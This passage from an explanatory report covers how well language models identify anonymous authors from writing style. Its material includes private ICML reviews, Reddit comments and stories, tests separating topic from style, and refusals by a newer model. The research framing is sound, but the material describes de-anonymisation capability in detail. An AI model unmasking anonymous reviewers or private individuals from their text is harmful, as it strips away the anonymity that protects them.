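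| Stories and novel extracts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open model in this part of the study, scored below 8% on every kind of text.

ICML is a machine-learning conference with anonymous reviewers. The 2020 reviews had never been public, and one of the researchers, who had helped run the conference, analysed them alone under ethics approval. The texts in the last four rows appeared online after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. A detector flagged about half of the journal reviews as AI-written, and without them Fable 5.2 scored 39.3%. For papers, naming any one author counted as correct, and for Reddit comments the model had to give the exact username.

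The ICML result is hard to explain by the guessing game, since few of the 3,342 reviewers can have described playing it. A short list of famous names doesn't explain it either, because reviewers wrote only about 4.5 reviews each on average, so Fable 5.2 must have told many people apart to get about 8,400 reviews right.

Obscurity protects people, as Mills said, but the models could still identify many who were far from famous. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 2% of comments by Reddit users who had not posted in that forum during the previous year, and 69% of those by users with more than 500 posts. It correctly attributed 4% of stories by writers without a profile on the book site Goodreads, and every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings there. The researchers also had the models rate their familiarity with each person from 0 to 3, given only the name. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed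 none of the ICML reviews by people it had rated 0, and 76% of those by people it had rated 3.

When Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more, it named the right author 87% of the time. That figure depends on the mix of authors, as the calculation with Piper's name did. Among texts by people who have published almost nothing, a larger share of its confident answers would be wrong.

A model can repeat the same wrong answer, so asking it again is a weaker test than it might seem. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on 1,240 Reddit comments. It gave the same answer every time for 404 of them, and 94 of those answers (23%) were wrong. *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* gives another example. Its author, Olli Järviniemi, wrote a short message in Finnish, and the model attributed it to Kaj Sotala, another Finnish writer, in 23 of 30 runs.

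Among the released models the study compares, Fable 5.2 has a larger pretrained model than Opus 5.5 and did better on every kind of text, with the largest relative gain on Reddit. One person's comments are a tiny part of the training text, so the result fits Huang and colleagues' account, in which larger models learn rarer patterns. The two models may also differ in data and post-training, and Fable 5.2 ran with a higher reasoning setting. That setting probably explains little of the gap, because raising Opus 5.5 to the same setting barely changed its accuracy on a smaller set of comments.

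The researchers also asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. On a sample of 860 documents, Fable 5.2 was right about who had written the prose 94% of the time and about who had come up with the ideas 97%. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could name the company behind nearly all AI-written texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no model was right more than 35% of the time for the eight other developers.

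### How much the topic gives away

Desai and colleagues tested how often Opus 5.5 could identify an author from a paper's topic alone. They used 34 new papers about language technology that the detector had classed as human-written. They gave the model only the topic and asked it to name two people who work on the problem, one senior and one early in their career. An answer counted if either person was an author. Opus 5.5 named an author for 12% of the papers when given five keywords and 53% when given the title and abstract. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote the paper, the figure was 76%.

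The 53% and 76% results don't show how much topic and style each contribute, because the abstract contains the authors' style as well as their topic. The full text adds more of their wording, but also more technical detail and the citations in the body. Five keywords contain hardly any style, but they also leave out most of what is specific about the topic. The difference between 53% and 76% is also only eight of the 34 papers.

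The same test on journal reviews separates the two better, because the reviewer didn't write the paper under review. Opus 5.5 correctly named the reviewer 2.0% of the time from the paper's title and abstract, and 28.4% of the time from the review itself. So the model needed something in the review, though this could be an opinion or a reference as well as a turn of phrase. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 80% of the reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the rest. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, so about three-quarters of Fable 5.2's correct answers came without one.

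Paraphrasing is the more direct test of style. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, keeping the meaning but making the author harder to recognise. These are Opus 5.5's scores, averaged over the two rewrites:

| Texts | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% |
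| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Wording seems to matter a great deal in private reviews and very little in papers, where the content mostly reveals who the authors are. The drop in accuracy after rewriting may overstate the importance of style, because a rewrite can lose small details of content, and text that reads like AI writing may make the model less likely to name anyone. The drop could also understate it if some of an author's style survives the rewrite.

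For the ICML reviews, the researchers ran neither of these tests and did not separate out reviews with self-citations, because that would have required new ethics approval. The study's best-known figure, 55%, is good evidence that models can identify authors from unpublished text, but without these checks it doesn't show how much of this is due to style.

The models' explanations can't settle the question either. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon check factual claims from four models' explanations against web searches, and the searches supported 96% of the claims it could assess. That is much better than the nonsense Piper received, but a claim about a reviewer can be true without being the reason the model named that reviewer.

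### Opus 4.8

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 six weeks after Opus 4.7. A minor blogger whom Opus 4.7 had often identified tried again with nearly the same prompts. Opus 4.8 refused much more often, and when it guessed, it never gave the right name. It identified another writer from 500 words of a forthcoming post, but failed on a different piece whose author Opus 4.7 could identify.

A refusal doesn't show that the newer model has lost the ability to name the author, because its post-training may have caused the refusal. Mowshowitz notes in the review *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic promoted Opus 4.8 mainly as more honest, and thinks the training for honesty and against flattery went quite far in some conditions. A model that has learned not to make claims it can't support may well decline to name a stranger.

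The same training could explain the wrong guesses. Suppose that whenever two models read unpublished text by a minor blogger, both give the blogger's name a probability of 30%, more than anyone else's. A model that always names its best candidate would be right every time. One that has learned to avoid naming private individuals on weak evidence would name somebody famous or nobody, so it would score zero even though it had the same information about the blogger.

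Desai and colleagues found that the same model can score very differently through different services. They gave Fable 5.2 the same 500 Reddit comments and the same question through two services. It named the right user 157 times through one and 22 times through the other, where it refused most of the requests.

This makes post-training a plausible explanation for Opus 4.8, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic may have changed the pretraining data, and some users thought Opus 4.8 was worse than its predecessor in other ways. The blogger also didn't report how many tests the zero was based on. Anthropic could settle the matter by comparing how much probability the two models gave to the right name before post-training.

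### Style is made of surface features

In subtraction, the pattern is easy to separate from the wording. An author's style is also an underlying pattern, but it consists of habits of punctuation, word choice and sentence length, so a model that ignored these surface features could not detect it.

"Surface" can mean that a feature is in the wording, or that it has no real connection to the right answer. An author's habit of opening sentences with "For" is a surface feature only in the first sense, because the habit comes from the author, who is the right answer.

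Many habits that are each weak evidence of authorship can together identify a writer. Suppose that ten habits always appear in Piper's writing, and that each appears independently in one in five texts by other people. Finding one of these habits in a text multiplies the odds that Piper wrote it, rather than another writer, by five. Finding all ten multiplies the odds by 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million. But friends pick up one another's habits. If a friend shares eight of the ten, only the other two help distinguish the friend from Piper, and the factor falls to 25. This would explain why a model with a good grasp of style would sometimes confuse Piper with the people she talks to.

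A sceptic could call this a long list of cues, and someone who thinks models learn deeper patterns could call it knowledge of an author, but for style these may be two descriptions of the same thing. Desai and colleagues compared texts by different AI models using only the frequencies of 150 common words and 16 features such as punctuation and sentence length. The more a model's writing resembled Claude's rather than GPT's on these measures, the more often Fable 5.2 and the other strong models attributed it to Claude (correlation 0.85).

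Models can match surface cues when they judge who wrote something. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked models to recognise the source of computer code. A simple trained classifier could tell GPT-5's code from other models' code 93% to 96% of the time, even after the researchers had standardised its appearance, so the code contained a reliable pattern. No language model without training for the task got more than 58% right on the same pairs. These models relied on the code's length and amount of documentation. Length is a poor guide to authorship because many programmers write long code.

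A better sign that a model has learned a person's style is that it can use that knowledge for something other than recognition. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the username and forum of each of 565 Reddit users, had it write two comments in each user's style, and then asked it who had written them. For 45% of the users it knew well and had recognised from real comments, it named the intended person for at least one of the two imitations. The figure was 4% for users it claimed to know well but had not recognised. The model seems to use the same knowledge for both writing and recognition. But because Opus 5.5 judged its own imitations, it could have put in one crude mannerism and then spotted it. Human readers who know the users' real comments would be better judges.
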